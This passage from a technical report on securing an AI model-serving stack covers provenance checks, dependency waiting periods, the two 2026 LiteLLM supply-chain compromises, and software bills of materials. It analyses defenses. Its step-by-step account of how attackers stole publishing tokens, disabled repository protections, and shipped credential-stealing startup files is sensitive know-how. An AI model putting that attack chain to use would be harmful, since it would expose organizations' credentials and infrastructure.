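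Registries and outside monitors can check provenance on users' behalf. SLSA recommends that registries compare provenance with the expected source before accepting an upload, because one check then protects every user. Monitors can do the same for packages already published, and projects can use public logs to notice signatures they didn't make.

Checks by registries and monitors cover less than a consumer's own. A registry's check at upload doesn't protect users if someone later compromises the registry, and a monitor's warning does nothing until somebody acts on it. PyPI rejects invalid attestations but still accepts packages that have none. A stricter registry could let projects refuse all token uploads, as npm and the Rust registry do. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of 41 malicious releases, this would have stopped the 20 that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none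 of the 21 published from stolen accounts, because whoever controls the account can change the setting.

The objection is therefore strong for public packages but weak for the company's own images. The company controls both the pipeline that builds those images and the cluster that runs them, so it can require provenance for every one without waiting for anyone else.

### Waiting before installing

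A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, makes an installer ignore releases younger than a set age. It works without signatures, as long as somebody finds the malware before the wait ends. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases, which had stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have blocked 40.

Waiting one day would also have avoided the fake mistralai release, but it might not have helped with torchtriton, which was available for several days. PyPI says it handled 92% of malware reports within 24 hours in 2025 and took up to four days for the hardest, so waiting a week is safer for a serving stack.

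Python's package installer, pip, recently added this option. Version 26.0 accepts a cutoff date (ichard26, 2026). Version 26.1 also accepts a rolling period, so one line in its configuration file can exclude releases less than seven days old (longform.social). The company should confirm that its installer strictly enforces the period, because recent versions of pnpm, which wait one day by default, install a newer release if no older one fits the request.

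The wait also delays security fixes. If attackers exploit a gateway's flaws within days, a week's delay could be worse than the risk of a poisoned release. PyPI advises combining the wait with a scanner for known flaws, and two common update tools skip the wait for security updates by default. The company could do the same after someone has reviewed the release. Malware may go unnoticed if everyone waits, although detection doesn't depend entirely on early users because security researchers also scan new PyPI uploads.

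Delaying upgrades doesn't protect users if an attacker changes an old version. A Python release can consist of many files for different systems, and PyPI used to let projects add files to a release years later. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that users had trusted for years. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains the change and reports no known attacks that added files to old releases this way.

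Some projects had relied on late uploads to support new versions of Python, but when PyPI checked the top 15,000 packages, only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. In the discussion before the change, *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a supporter argued that a limit on late uploads mainly makes attacks easier to clean up, but also protects users who pin a version number without a digest. An attacker can still publish a new version or add a file during the first 14 days.

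PyPI warns users not to rely on the limit yet, because no standard defines when a release is closed. The company can protect itself with a lock file that records the digest of every package file. The installer then rejects any file that someone added later, whatever its version number.

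## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026 as a test of signed releases

Attackers published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway twice in 2026. In March, they used a stolen token to upload the files to PyPI. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline with short-lived publishing credentials, signatures and a separate approval step. In October, an attacker made the new pipeline build and sign malware. The two attacks are an unusually direct test of signed releases because they hit the same project before and after it adopted them.

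### March: a stolen publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that on March 19 the TeamPCP group used stolen credentials to publish a compromised version of the scanner. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically as part of its security checks. The compromised scanner could read the build machine's environment, which let the attackers steal LiteLLM's PyPI tokens.

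On March 24 the attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. *Security Townhall Updates*, which gives this timeline, says the early evidence pointed to a direct upload that bypassed the official build workflows. This fits a finding by outside researchers at Endor Labs, cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, that the malicious code wasn't in the project's GitHub repository.

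In version 1.82.7 the malware ran when a program imported the gateway's main file. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python processes every time it starts, so any Python program in the same environment could trigger the malware. The malware collected environment variables, login keys, and cloud and Kubernetes credentials. According to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd*, it encrypted them and sent them to a different outside domain for each version. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters by starting privileged pods on every machine.

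Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and about 1 hour 12 minutes from that report to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits its download count better. It recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, which would be only 68,000 in 40 minutes. At that rate, there would be about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installs didn't specify a version and took the newest one.

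Dholakia and Jaffer report that users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because its build pins the version of every dependency. People who had not installed LiteLLM themselves could still be affected if another package they used, such as an agent framework, depended on it without pinning its version.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analyzed a 153 GB archive of the stolen data, containing 433,909 files. It matched 118,829 of them, all copied from automated build machines, to 2,488 corporate domains. Many of the other files have no identifiable owner. CloudSEK, another security company, studied a similar set of files and counted nearly 2,500 exposed organizations, but stressed that exposure doesn't prove a break-in.

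### The new release pipeline

LiteLLM paused its releases and hired Google's Mandiant team to help investigate. It also checked older versions by comparing the published files with their source code. On March 30 it announced version 1.83.0, the first from its new pipeline. LiteLLM said the pipeline would limit what each package could access and keep fewer secrets in environment variables, which addresses how Trivy had obtained the tokens.

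IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the protections in place by October:

- PyPI accepted releases through Trusted Publishing, without a stored upload token.
- A separate, private repository ran the releases.
- Cosign signed the container images.
- Image tags were fixed, so nobody could move an existing version's tag to different contents.
- Only an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office could approve a release.

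The signatures used a single long-lived key, with the public half in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. Dholakia and Jaffer recommended fetching the public key from a specific commit, but they also offered a shorter command that fetched it by release tag and relied on GitHub's tag protection.

These changes would probably have stopped the March attack as it happened, because the build system would have held no PyPI token to steal. But a poisoned scanner inside the release job could still have published a release, as in the TanStack attack.

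### October: the pipeline signs malware

LiteLLM published its root-cause analysis on October 23. The account below follows Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), which corrects several of the company's earlier statements.

1. On May 27 someone committed a configuration file to a public LiteLLM repository. It contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
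2. On October 10, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that it used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave full access to every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but it doesn't ask this of someone using such a token.
3. The attacker added workflows to internal repositories that sent out any secrets the build system could read. This produced GitHub tokens for two engineers, along with credentials for other internal systems.
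4. The attacker tried to change the release repository so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else, but couldn't get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the repository's protections and push the change anyway.
5. On October 21 the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The fifth step worked because LiteLLM had relaxed the office-laptop rule earlier that week to get bug fixes out faster. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them.

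The new source was Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. The pipeline built version 1.107.0 from the lookalike, then signed and published it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) adds that the attacker used a third account to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

At first LiteLLM believed that the attacker had found the GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal gateway exposed to the internet, and several news reports repeated this explanation. The October 23 analysis instead attributed the theft of the tokens to the unrevoked master key. Zanki (2026) independently found in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran* that the workflows ran 11 days before the release, which matches LiteLLM's date of October 10.

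The PyPI package was online from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, the malicious images appeared at 11:46 and remained available until 13:51 on GitHub's container registry and until 14:20 on Docker Hub. Wang explains that LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to its Docker registry.

The Vanguard USA reports that the cloud security company Wiz estimated 49,000 downloads of the malicious version from PyPI. Socket, another security company, puts LiteLLM's normal rate at 23 million downloads a week, or about 230,000 in the 101 minutes that Wiz says the package was available. On those figures, about a fifth of installs took the malicious version, compared with nearly half in March. More users may have been pinning their versions by October, but the comparison is rough because the two counts come from different organizations and download rates vary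 during the day.

The attacker added three files to the package and left the application's code unchanged. The files ran whenever Python started, so even running pip to remove the package triggered the malware, and victims had to delete the files by other means first. The malware copied credentials from the machine and searched the gateway's database for keys to outside model providers. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

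### The controls applied to both attacks

The table applies six controls to each attack. "Reported" marks what a named source established, and "inferred" marks what would probably have happened if the example company had used the control.

| Control | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Inferred: an image signature check wouldn't have covered the malicious Python package | Reported: the pipeline signed the release. Inferred: the malicious image would have passed |
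| Source repository in the build record | Inferred: a required record would have blocked the direct upload, but probably genuine releases too, since LiteLLM hadn't yet adopted Trusted Publishing | Reported: the image's record listed Berri-AI/litellm. Inferred: an exact comparison would have blocked the image |
| Pinned versions | Reported: the official image, which pinned its dependencies, was safe | Reported: earlier versions were safe. Inferred: a pin to one of them would have kept the malware out |
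| One-day waiting period | Inferred: would have blocked both versions | Inferred: would have blocked the package, but not an image that the company pulled by tag |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Inferred: the malware would have run but couldn't have sent data to its usual domains | Inferred: the same, and it couldn't have downloaded further code from an unlisted server |
| Short-lived credentials | Inferred: LiteLLM would have had no stored PyPI token to lose | Reported: Trusted Publishing was in use and didn't prevent the release. Inferred: an expiring master key would have closed the way in |

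### Signatures and source records

A customer who checked the malicious October image with cosign would have correctly found that LiteLLM's pipeline had signed it. But Help Net Security reports that the image's build record listed its source as Berri-AI/litellm. A program comparing that name with the correct one, BerriAI/litellm, would have caught the extra hyphen, which a person could easily miss.

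A source check might not work against the next attacker. The October attacker controlled the release workflow. If that workflow wrote its own build record, the attacker could have entered the correct repository name, and probably would have if customers were known to check it. SLSA Build Level 3 is meant to prevent such forgery, but it is unclear whether LiteLLM's pipeline met that level.

The lookalike name also appears in the record for the image, but the example company installs the Python package. Public reports don't describe a PyPI attestation for version 1.107.0. If there was one, it probably listed the usual release repository and workflow, because they uploaded the package. A check of the publisher alone would then have accepted the malicious release.

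Comparing the package with the official source would have exposed both attacks. In March the malicious code wasn't on GitHub, and in October the official source tag for version 1.107.0 was clean. The October attack could have been found without a full rebuild, because a list of the package's files would have shown three startup files that weren't in the source.

### One token behind every approval

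On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM said that the attacker had to defeat several independent security controls. Its later analysis suggests that the controls were much less independent. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the office-laptop rule even if LiteLLM had left it in place. The attacker probably used the engineers' tokens to make the release look normal in the logs.

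The stricter rules made the attack harder. A stolen PyPI token had been enough in March, but the October attacker needed an owner's access and failed to get a malicious change approved in the ordinary way. Turning off the protections was much more visible, but nobody at LiteLLM seems to have reacted before the release. The company learned of the malicious version shortly before 13:00 UTC, more than an hour after publication.

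LiteLLM could have set up an alert, like the one in Google's emergency override, to notify people outside the GitHub organization whenever someone disabled a protection on the release repository. A delay between that change and the next release would have given them time to respond. Both would have had to run somewhere the owner's token couldn't reach, or the attacker could have turned them off too.

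### Pins and waiting periods

Pinning has the best evidence behind it because it protected LiteLLM's own image in March. The Korean-language summary *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) lists the people affected in October as those who installed the package without a fixed version or ran one of the malicious images. These included images with the version's own tag and images tagged "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". Locking the tags of individual versions hadn't helped people who used the last three tags, because those are meant to move with each release.

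The pin has to cover indirect dependencies as well. If the example company pins LiteLLM but installs an agent framework in another environment, that framework may bring in the newest LiteLLM. A lock file with digests for every package prevents this. But if an engineer updates the lock file at noon on October 21, the file will record the digest of the malicious package, and every install from that file will include it.

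A one-day wait would have covered that case, because PyPI removed the malicious package within three hours both times. The installer's wait doesn't apply to container images, but the company could get the same protection by copying each new image into its own registry and holding it there for a day before use.

The two attacks give conflicting evidence on whether detection depends on early users. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that the March attack was discovered when the package crashed inside a researcher's code editor. If everyone had waited to install the release, that discovery might have come later. According to TecnoAndroid, several security companies spotted the October release within six minutes, without depending on a victim to notice a fault.

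Early detection didn't protect people who installed the package immediately, however. PyPI removed it more than an hour and a half after those companies found it. When Socket published *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) at 13:41 UTC, the PyPI package was gone but Docker Hub was still serving the images.

### Outbound rules and expiring credentials

An outbound rule on the gateway pod would have come too late for many victims. Hudson Rock's archive contains a large number of files from build machines, where the malware could run as soon as a job installed the package. The example company therefore also needs to limit its build machines' outbound connections to the registries and repositories that its builds use.

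The rule also has to list exact domains. One of the March domains and the October domain contained LiteLLM's name but didn't belong to the project, so an engineer reviewing blocked connections might have approved them by mistake. The October malware checked a reference on GitHub every hour and then downloaded code from another server. A list that included GitHub would have allowed the check but blocked the download, unless it also included that server.

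Credentials that expired after an hour would have been less useful to the October attacker, who was testing stolen ones within about four and a half hours. But the malware checked every hour for more code to run, so it could have collected new credentials as they were issued. Keys to outside model providers often don't expire at all, so the company would have to replace any that were in the gateway's database.

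Expiry would have helped LiteLLM itself much earlier. If the master key published on May 27 had expired after 30 days, it would have stopped working on June 26, more than three months before the attacker used it. Revoking it in May, as the team had intended, would also have disabled it before the attack. The attacker might have found another way in, but using this key required no software flaw.

### Changes since October

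LiteLLM first responded by locking its public registries and removing every member from its GitHub organization except one account that it was confident the attacker hadn't reached. Wang says the company then began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services because it assumed the attacker had copied them.

On October 27 LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that will give customers with access fixes for the most severe flaws before the public gets them, because attackers can now use AI agents to work out an attack from a published patch. The October attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's existing private registry for enterprise customers. If the example company stays on the public package, it will get severe fixes later, which makes it more important to exempt reviewed security updates from its waiting period.

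LiteLLM also replaced its image-signing key on October 23. A week later it added the new key's fingerprint to its incident post and noted that GitHub now showed the commit with the change as verified. If customers keep trusting the old key, a stored copy of the malicious image will still pass signature checks. If they stop, the checks will presumably reject version 1.106.2, which LiteLLM told victims to go back to. Customers can avoid both problems by accepting the old key only for image digests they know to be good.

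Since November 15, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, LiteLLM has used keyless cosign signatures instead of a stored key. The new signatures would probably not have stopped the October attack. The verification command for a December 4 release, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), requires a signature from the release workflow on the main branch of BerriAI/project-releaser. The attacker changed that repository in October, and a release from the altered workflow on the same branch would have the same signing identity. To catch a repeat, the example company would also have to check that the image's build record lists BerriAI/litellm as the source of the code.

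## Software bills of materials for serving software and models

After an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October, a company has to find every place where it runs the malicious version. A software bill of materials (SBOM) should let the company look up those places. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes an SBOM as a nested inventory, a list of the ingredients that make up a piece of software. Each component can have components of its own, so the list should include packages that nobody at the company chose directly.

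Four other records overlap with an SBOM but don't replace it:

| Record | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file | The exact packages an installer should fetch for one project | Anything from outside that package manager, and proof that the build used the file |
| Vulnerability scan | Known flaws found on a given day | Flaws that people discover later |
| Build provenance | The source, builder and instructions behind an artifact | Often, a full list of the packages inside |
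| Model card | A developer's description of a model's purpose, training and limits | The software that serves the model |

Common vulnerability scanners generate an SBOM in the background and look up its entries in public databases of security flaws (Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*). If the SBOM leaves out a package, the scan will miss that package's flaws.

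### The two formats and a sample entry

Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Both are machine-readable, and CISA tells organizations to accept any widely used format. For a simple inventory, the two differ mainly in layout. SPDX lists the software being described alongside its dependencies, while CycloneDX puts that software in a separate metadata section.

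Suppose the example company's support agent uses a Python framework called agent-kit, which in turn uses LiteLLM to call models. A shortened CycloneDX record for the agent's image could look like this, with an invented framework and invented digests:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-10-21T12:05:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [{"phase": "post-build"}],
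    "component": {
      "type": "container",
      "bom-ref": "support-agent-image",
      "name": "example-co/support-agent",
      "version": "sha256:c40b..."
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "agent-kit",
      "name": "agent-kit",
      "version": "3.2.0",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/agent-kit@3.2.0"
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "litellm",
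      "name": "litellm",
      "version": "1.107.0",
      "supplier": {"name": "BerriAI"},
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e91d..."}],
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {"ref": "support-agent-image", "dependsOn": ["agent-kit"]},
    {"ref": "agent-kit", "dependsOn": ["litellm"]}
  ]
}
```

The purl, or package URL, is a standard identifier that combines the registry, name and version, so a program can search for it without guessing how a tool spells the name. The last section shows that the image depends on agent-kit, which depends on LiteLLM. The phase "post-build" means a tool made the list from the finished image.

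### Known flaws and VEX

A component can have a known flaw that nobody can exploit in a particular product. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement gives one product's status for one flaw as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. It is usually kept separate from the SBOM because a flaw's status changes as people investigate it, while the components of a release stay the same.

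Benedetti and colleagues include a scan result that shows why this is useful. The scanner found version 2.31.0 of requests, a popular Python library for web connections, and matched it to CVE-2024-35195, a medium-severity flaw in every version before 2.32.0. The flaw matters only if a program turns off certificate checks for one connection and then relies on them for later connections to the same host. If the support agent never turns the checks off, its developer can declare the agent "not affected" and give the reason, and the company can upgrade at its normal pace.

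The company has to trust whoever wrote the VEX statement, since a mistaken "not affected" hides a real problem. VEX also helps little with a malicious package. LiteLLM 1.107.0 ran its malware whenever Python started, so it didn't matter which of the package's functions a product called.

### Finding LiteLLM 1.107.0

On the afternoon of October 21, the company wants to know which of its running services contain LiteLLM 1.107.0. The attacker's release had reached both PyPI and the container registries, so checking the company's own list of Python packages isn't enough. With SBOMs, the search goes like this:

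1. A program asks Kubernetes for the digest of every image in use, including those of init containers and scheduled jobs.
2. It looks up the SBOM stored for each digest.
3. It searches each SBOM for the identifier pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0.
4. For each match, it follows the dependencies back to the package that brought LiteLLM in, so that engineers know what to pin.
5. It reports any image without an SBOM as unknown.

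| Running service | How LiteLLM got there | Version found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The company installed and pinned it | 1.106.2 | No match |
| Support agent | agent-kit depends on it | 1.107.0 | Match |
| Model testing | The image builds on LiteLLM's own "latest" image | 1.107.0 | Match |
| Inference server | It isn't installed | None | No match |
| Old reporting tool | The image has no SBOM | Unknown | Inspect by hand |

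The support agent is the match people would probably miss, because LiteLLM doesn't appear in its source code and the team that wrote it may not know that agent-kit uses LiteLLM.

An SBOM made from the source code alone would miss it too. The agent's list of requirements has one line, for agent-kit 3.2.0. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) gives such files as a cause of incomplete SBOMs because they contain only direct dependencies. Some tools also ignore unpinned packages, and others guess their versions. A tool can't read the versions of indirect dependencies from the source, because pip chooses them when it installs them.

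PyPI offered the malicious release from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Suppose agent-kit accepts any recent LiteLLM and the company built the same commit three times that day:

| Build time (UTC) | LiteLLM version installed | LiteLLM version in a source-only SBOM |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | An earlier one | None listed |
| 12:00 | 1.107.0 | None listed |
| 14:00 | An earlier one | None listed |

A more capable tool might query PyPI for the version the installer would choose. If an engineer ran it at 15:00 to investigate the noon build, it would report a safe version, because PyPI had removed the malicious one by then. A lock file in the source would avoid the problem, but only if the build installed from it.

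*Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) reports that CISA and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, distinguish six types of SBOM by the stage at which they are made: design, source, build, analyzed, deployed and runtime. To answer its query, the company needs at least an SBOM of each finished image and a record of which images are running. These would still miss any package that a startup script installs after the container starts. For services that use such scripts, the company has to inspect the running container or, better, forbid installs at startup.

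A list of running services also leaves out anything that ran the malware and has since stopped. If a build job installed LiteLLM at noon and finished five minutes later, the malware has had time to copy its credentials. The same is true of a pod that Kubernetes replaced at one o'clock. The company therefore has to keep old SBOMs and a history of deployments, and make SBOMs for the images its build jobs use.

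### How accurate the generators are

Under CISA's standard for coverage, if an SBOM doesn't list a component, its recipient should be able to conclude that a new flaw in that component doesn't affect them. Measurements of the tools that generate SBOMs suggest that companies can't safely draw that conclusion yet, at least for Python.

In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested four SBOM generators on GitHub source repositories. For 200 Python projects, they installed everything in a fresh environment, recorded what pip had installed and compared the SBOMs with that record. Recall is the share of installed packages that the SBOM listed, and precision is the share of listed packages that were installed. The version column shows version accuracy only for the packages a tool found. The last column is recall times version accuracy, a rough estimate of how often a search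 for one exact version would succeed.

| Generator | Recall | Precision | Correct version | Found with correct version (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% | 46% |
| GitHub | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% | 12% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% | 11% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 20.3% | 27.4% | 9% |

On these figures, a search for LiteLLM 1.107.0 would fail more than half the time with every tool. The estimate is rough because it multiplies percentages averaged over projects, which doesn't give an exact success rate.

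Much of the trouble comes from how Python developers declare their dependencies. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 entries without a version in GitHub's SBOMs for Python projects and found that in 62% of cases, the project's requirements file hadn't specified one. The tools did far better where exact versions were available. On JavaScript projects with lock files, GitHub's recall was 86.7%, and 90.4% of its versions were correct. That test was easier, though, because the results were checked against the same lock files.

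Different tools also produce different SBOMs for the same project. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six generators on 3,287 repositories in October 2024 and again with newer versions a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs. Averaged over pairs of tools, agreement on which packages a Python project contained was 10.1% in the first round and 8.4% in the second. For Java it fell from 12.8% to 8.7%, and for C and C++ from 7.8% to 6.8%. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. Updating a tool also changed its results. On average, a generator's new Python lists agreed only 47% with its lists from the year before.

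The studies disagree about which tool is best. Microsoft's tool found 66.4% of Python packages in Bhuiyan and colleagues' study but only 24.4% in Wang and colleagues' study. Bhuiyan's team checked the tools against the packages that pip installed, including indirect dependencies, while Wang's team checked them against a list built from the projects' source code. A company choosing a generator should therefore test it on its own images instead of relying on a published ranking.

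CISA is more optimistic. It dropped an older rule on tolerating mistakes partly because, it says, recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". The two studies give little support for that when the SBOM is generated from source code. They are less informative about SBOMs of finished images, where Python's installer records each package and its exact version. Generating an SBOM from those records is much easier, which is another reason for the example company to scan its images.

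The package manager could also produce an SBOM. Benedetti and colleagues extended pip with a command that works out dependencies the way an installation would and writes them to an SBOM. When they gave these SBOMs to a vulnerability scanner, it raised about a tenth as many false alarms as it did with SBOMs from the best existing tool.

SBOM errors can also be deliberate. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites research showing that an attacker can write a dependency file that an SBOM generator reads differently from the installer, so that the installer fetches a package the SBOM doesn't list. Scanning the finished image helps here too, because the package has to be in the image to run.

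### What SBOMs of serving images leave out

A scan of the finished image finds packages that an installer recorded, but an inference server also contains third-party code added in other ways. Reichmann and colleagues tested five SBOM generators on small programs in six languages, using components they had made themselves so that they knew what the tools should find. The tools handled packages from package managers fairly well, but none detected a source file copied from another project or a call to the C library that the operating system supplies.

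Copied code is common in serving software, and an SBOM can miss it. Oligo Security found that SGLang's vulnerable messaging code was adapted from vLLM. A company that searched its SBOMs for vLLM after the flaw became public would probably have missed its SGLang servers. CISA suggests listing borrowed code as if it were a local fork of the original project. Someone has to do that by hand, and often only the developers who copied a file know where it came from.

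Compiled libraries for accelerators are even harder to inventory. vLLM's package includes compiled code, and a compiler can merge another library into that code without leaving a package record. In tests by Reichmann and colleagues, two of the five tools recognized a library bundled into a Java program, but none recognized one merged into a C or Rust program. NVIDIA's driver libraries usually aren't in the image, because the container runtime adds them from the host machine when the container starts. The company therefore needs a separate inventory of its machines to know which driver version a server is using.

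The weights are missing for a similar reason. If the storage initializer downloads them at startup, an SBOM of the inference server's image can't include them, and two pods with identical SBOMs can serve different models. Delivering the weights as an image volume gives the model its own digest, to which the company can attach a bill of materials.

Definitions of a component also differ. Reichmann and colleagues propose counting any outside part that ships as executable code or runs with the product. A safetensors file contains only numbers, so the weights probably wouldn't count by that definition. CISA's guidance lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code. An SBOM of the example stack could therefore omit the 140 GB weights file, which determines most of the stack's answers, and still follow that guidance.

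### Bills of materials for models

Both formats can now describe models. CycloneDX has a component type called "machine-learning-model". According to *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for checking AI SBOMs, the format can store the training method in an attached model card and list each dataset as a separate component. SPDX 3 divides its fields into profiles. Its AI profile covers details such as the model's type, training and known limitations. Its dataset profile covers how people collected and prepared the data, its size and whether it includes sensitive personal information. A relationship called "trainedOn" connects a model to a dataset.

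The fullest official list of what to record is in guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published on May 12. The guidance sorts the information into seven clusters: the SBOM itself, the AI system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance. The models cluster has 13 elements, including a digest of the model's files and the algorithm used to compute it.

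Suppose the example company adapts the public model to its own support conversations and stores the result as an adapter. Its record could contain:

| Part | What to record | Question it can answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Developer, version, digest of the signed manifest | Which services use a model that its developer has withdrawn? |
| Adapter | Digest, the base model it belongs to, the training job | Which adapters have to be retrained if the base model changes? |
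| Support conversations | Digest, dates covered, whether they contain personal data | Which models learned from a customer's records? |
| Chat template | Digest and source | Which services use an altered template? |

The links between the rows matter as much as the rows. The G7 guidance gives a model's ancestry as one example of what to put in its general description, but a program can't reliably search that description. The company should also record each adapter's ancestry in the guidance's element for relationships, which can state that one component derives from another. The guidance has no separate element for adapters, so two companies might record the same adapter differently.

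Records will be incomplete for models the company didn't develop itself. Developers of open-weight models often publish the weights and some test results but say little about the training data, and nobody can work out a complete list of training data from the weights. It makes sense to follow CISA's rule for ordinary software, which is to state whether missing information is unknown or whether the author is withholding it. The dataset fields for the example company's base model would probably contain "unknown", which the company should treat as a reason to test the model more carefully.

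In an SC Media (2026) column, Dana Simberkoff, the security chief of the software company AvePoint, wants AI SBOMs to cover much more, including prompts, permissions and the tools an agent can use. After an incident, such a list would help investigators see what a misbehaving agent could reach. But the list would change constantly, and permissions copied into an SBOM could soon be wrong. A company already keeps these permissions in its access policy, so a link to the current policy is probably better.

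### The rules in December 2026

No general law requires the example company to keep an SBOM of its serving stack today. The main rules and guidance are:

| Source | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding law, with its main duties still to come | A machine-readable SBOM for products with digital elements |
| US memorandum M-26-05 | In force since January 2026 | Agencies may require an SBOM by contract |
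| CISA's minimum elements | Voluntary, July 2026 | 17 data fields, with indirect dependencies included |
| G7 guidance on AI | Voluntary, May 2026 | Extra information on models, datasets and infrastructure |

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation. Under the act as adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws from September 11, 2026, and meet most other duties, including the SBOM, from December 11, 2027. The SBOM has to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". An SBOM for the support agent could meet that minimum by listing agent-kit but not LiteLLM, and the company's query would then fail. The act covers products sold in the EU, including remote processing that a product needs to work. A service that only answers requests over the internet probably falls outside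 the act, but software that the company sells could be covered.

US federal policy became looser this year. The Biden administration had required agencies to obtain statements from software producers confirming that they followed secure development practices. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that the White House budget office withdrew the two memoranda behind that requirement on January 23, calling the old process "unproven and burdensome". The replacement, the White House's *Adopting a Risk based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), lets each agency decide whether to put an SBOM clause in its contracts. An agency that uses such a clause for a cloud platform should ask for an SBOM of the "runtime production environment". The worked query should target that SBOM because the query is about what is running, not what is in the source.

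CISA published its minimum elements for an SBOM on July 29 with 17 partner organizations from the United States and 13 other countries. They replace a 2021 list and add, among other things, each component's digest and license, the tool that made the SBOM, and the stage at which the tool made it. Under the 2021 list, an SBOM needed only top-level dependencies, but it should now include every component at every level. The document creates no new legal duties, but customers can copy its fields into their contracts. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined SBOMs that GitHub had generated for 10,000 repositories, and none fully met even the 2021 list because they didn't name the components' suppliers.

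The G7 guidance adds to the ordinary SBOM elements. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the guidance to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding, but parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act will be once they take effect. Germany, India and Japan have their own SBOM guidance, so a company that sells in several countries may have to meet slightly different lists of elements.

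### Whether an SBOM can prevent an attack

An SBOM blocks nothing by itself, unlike a network policy, which blocks connections even if nobody is watching. On October 21, a perfect SBOM of the support agent would have listed LiteLLM 1.107.0 correctly while the malware ran. The SBOM generator also runs after the installer has finished, by which time the malware may already have read the build machine's credentials. Advocates still often count SBOMs among the defenses that stop attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* misleadingly groups them with signatures, admission control and network policies as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others cover.

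An SBOM can help prevent harm if a policy acts on it. The company could add one of three rules to its admission control:

- Refuse any image that has no SBOM. This keeps the inventory complete but would have admitted the malicious version.
- Refuse any image that contains a known bad component. This would have stopped new pods with LiteLLM 1.107.0, but only after someone had identified it and added it to the list.
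- Refuse any image with a component that the company hasn't approved. This would have stopped new pods from the first minute, because nobody had approved version 1.107.0.

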